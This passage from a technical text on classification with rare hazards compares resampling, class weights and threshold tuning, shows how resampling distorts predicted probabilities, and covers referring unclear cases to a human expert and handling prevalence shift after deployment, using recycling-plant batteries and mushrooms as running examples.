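Many designers change the training instead of the threshold. Class weights make an error on a hazard count more while the classifier learns. With resampling, the designer discards harmless items (undersampling) or adds examples of hazards (oversampling). SMOTE, the best-known form of oversampling, creates new examples by mixing the features of a real hazard with those of a similar one.

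In theory, resampling can have the same effect as lowering the threshold. Keeping all the hazardous items but only one in every r harmless ones multiplies by r the odds that a given item is hazardous. A threshold of 0.5 after resampling is then equivalent to a threshold of 1/(1 + r) before it. Elkan proved a general version of this result, but also argued that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision tree methods produce. Undersampling can also waste a lot of data, since matching a cost ratio of 500 would leave the plant with only about 20 of its 9,800 harmless items to train on.

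The more serious objection is that resampling distorts the probabilities. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, predicted ovarian cancer in 3,369 women with a tumour, of whom 20% had cancer. They used logistic regression, with and without three kinds of resampling:

| | Recall | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
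| Original data, threshold 0.5 | 29–31% | 96% |
| Original data with a threshold of 0.19, or resampled data with 0.5 | 69–75% | 74–78% |

Moving the threshold raised recall about as much as resampling did, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. But after resampling, a woman with a predicted risk of 50% had a real risk of roughly 20%. In simulations where 1% of patients had the condition, a prediction of 50% meant a real risk of about 1%. A doctor who applied a cost-based threshold to such predictions would refer far too many patients for surgery.

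van den Goorbergh and colleagues largely removed the overestimation by recalibrating on the original data. They consider this worth the effort only if resampling makes the classifier better at ranking patients, and in their study it did not.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, found much the same in ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and several kinds of model. Resampling changed the ROC area by 0.01 or less on average and generally made the probabilities worse. The one exception was predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the ROC area from 0.88 to 0.91, although precision-recall performance fell. The study tested only resampling to equal class sizes, and milder resampling might do less damage.

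In Liu's study of five datasets, SMOTE raised the average calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.061 and improved the ROC area from 0.850 to 0.867. Class weights raised the error to 0.058, and undersampling raised it to 0.186. Recalibrating after SMOTE reduced the error to 0.021, but Liu did not recalibrate the model trained on the original data, so the reduction may be due entirely to recalibration.

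On the most imbalanced dataset, undersampling left about 50 training items, and the calibration error was 0.395. Liu attributes the error more to the small number of items than to undersampling itself, because a balanced random sample of the same size did equally badly. But undersampling produces a balanced random sample of that size, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent review, helps explain the disagreement. In its benchmark of 106 datasets and six kinds of classifier, SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of cases on the geometric mean of the two recalls, but in 49.7% on the ROC area and 34.3% on the precision-recall area. The geometric mean, unlike the two areas, depends on the threshold, so most of the apparent benefit came from shifting the balance between misses and false alarms. With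 random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold gave a better geometric mean than SMOTE, and class weights performed about as well as SMOTE.

Oversampling works better with weaker methods. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by Kovács in which SMOTE raised the average area under the ROC curve for decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. That benchmark included no strong ensemble methods and no tuned thresholds. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of published applications resample the data before splitting off a test set, which puts near-copies of test items into the training data.

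For data in tables, a designer should normally train a strong classifier on the original data and then adjust the threshold. The evidence does not cover photographs of mushrooms or snakes, where a network may need extra examples of a rare class to learn what it looks like.

Designers who weight errors in training must avoid correcting for the same difference in harm again when they set the threshold. If errors on batteries have a weight of 500 in training, the classifier's odds are already about 500 times too high. Applying the threshold of 1/501 as well would set off an alarm for any item with a true probability above roughly one in 250,000.

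### Sending unclear cases to a person

A third option besides an alarm and silence, like the extra tests in Ferrer's tumour example, is to ask a person.

Suppose that eating a poisonous mushroom costs 1,000, throwing away an edible one costs 10, and asking an expert costs 1. For a mushroom with probability p of being poisonous, the expected costs are:

- 1,000p for calling it edible,
- 10 × (1 − p) for throwing it away,
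- 1 for asking, if the expert is always right.

Asking an expert has the lowest expected loss if p, the probability that a mushroom is poisonous, is between 0.1% and 90%. Without an expert, the user should throw away every mushroom with p above about 1%. The expert therefore saves many edible mushrooms and also catches some poisonous ones that the classifier alone would have let through.

The result changes a great deal if the expert makes mistakes. If the expert misses one poisonous mushroom in ten but never rejects an edible one, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 100p. Asking is then the best choice only when p, the probability that the mushroom is poisonous, is between about 0.11% and 8%. Above that, the user should throw the mushroom away without asking, because even a small chance that the expert wrongly calls it edible is too dangerous.

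An expert's time is limited too, so referral needs its own alarm budget. If there are too many unclear cases, the expert should see those where a second opinion would reduce expected loss most. Referral also can't correct a confident mistake, because a case such as a death cap with an estimated 0.05% probability of being hazardous never reaches the expert.

### What changes after deployment

If hazards become rarer but look the same, the probabilities need correcting. The correction multiplies the odds for each item:

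new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

If the plant starts taking household waste, where one item in 1,000 is a battery instead of one in 50, the odds that an item is a battery fall to about a twentieth of what they were. Keeping the threshold at 0.002 on the corrected probabilities is then the same as raising it to about 0.04 on the old scores. Recall drops from 99% to between 92% and 95%. This is the right decision on cost because each additional battery caught now comes with far more false alarms.

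The threshold set by a recall floor stays the same when hazards become rarer, because it depends only on the hazards. At 0.02, recall is still 95%, but false alarms rise from three to about 65 for each battery caught. Minimizing the number of errors has the opposite weakness, because the threshold moves as hazards become rarer and can miss more of them. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an artificial example with a 5% limit on one class's error rate. When that class became half as common as the other, the Neyman–Pearson threshold, which enforces the limit, stayed the same. The threshold with the fewest errors moved and got 25.7% of the class wrong.

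No threshold rule remains reliable if the hazards change. Suppose 10% of next year's batteries are in a new kind of vape that the classifier always misses. If it misses 5% of the other batteries, it misses 14.5% overall, whatever guarantee the plant started with.

Angelopoulos and colleagues allow for a known change by giving some calibration cases more weight. If vapes become twice as common, for example, those in the calibration set count for more. Weighting can't help with a type that the calibration set doesn't contain. They also give a general limit on the damage from any change, but it adds up the difference between old and new hazards once for every calibration case. With 200 cases and a difference of 10%, the limit is far above 100%, which makes it useless. If the batteries are independent of one another, a simpler argument gives a tighter limit. The plant fixed the threshold before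 the new batteries arrived, so a change that affects 10% of them can raise the miss rate by at most ten percentage points.

Staff at the plant may not notice such a change. A sudden rise or fall in the number of alarms is easy to see, but a new type of battery that never sets off an alarm barely changes that number. Staff would find it only by opening a random sample of unflagged items or by tracing the cause of a fire. They would then need fresh batteries in the new proportions to reset the threshold. For a miss rate of at most 5%, the conformal guarantee requires at least 19 batteries and the Neyman–Pearson guarantee at least 59.
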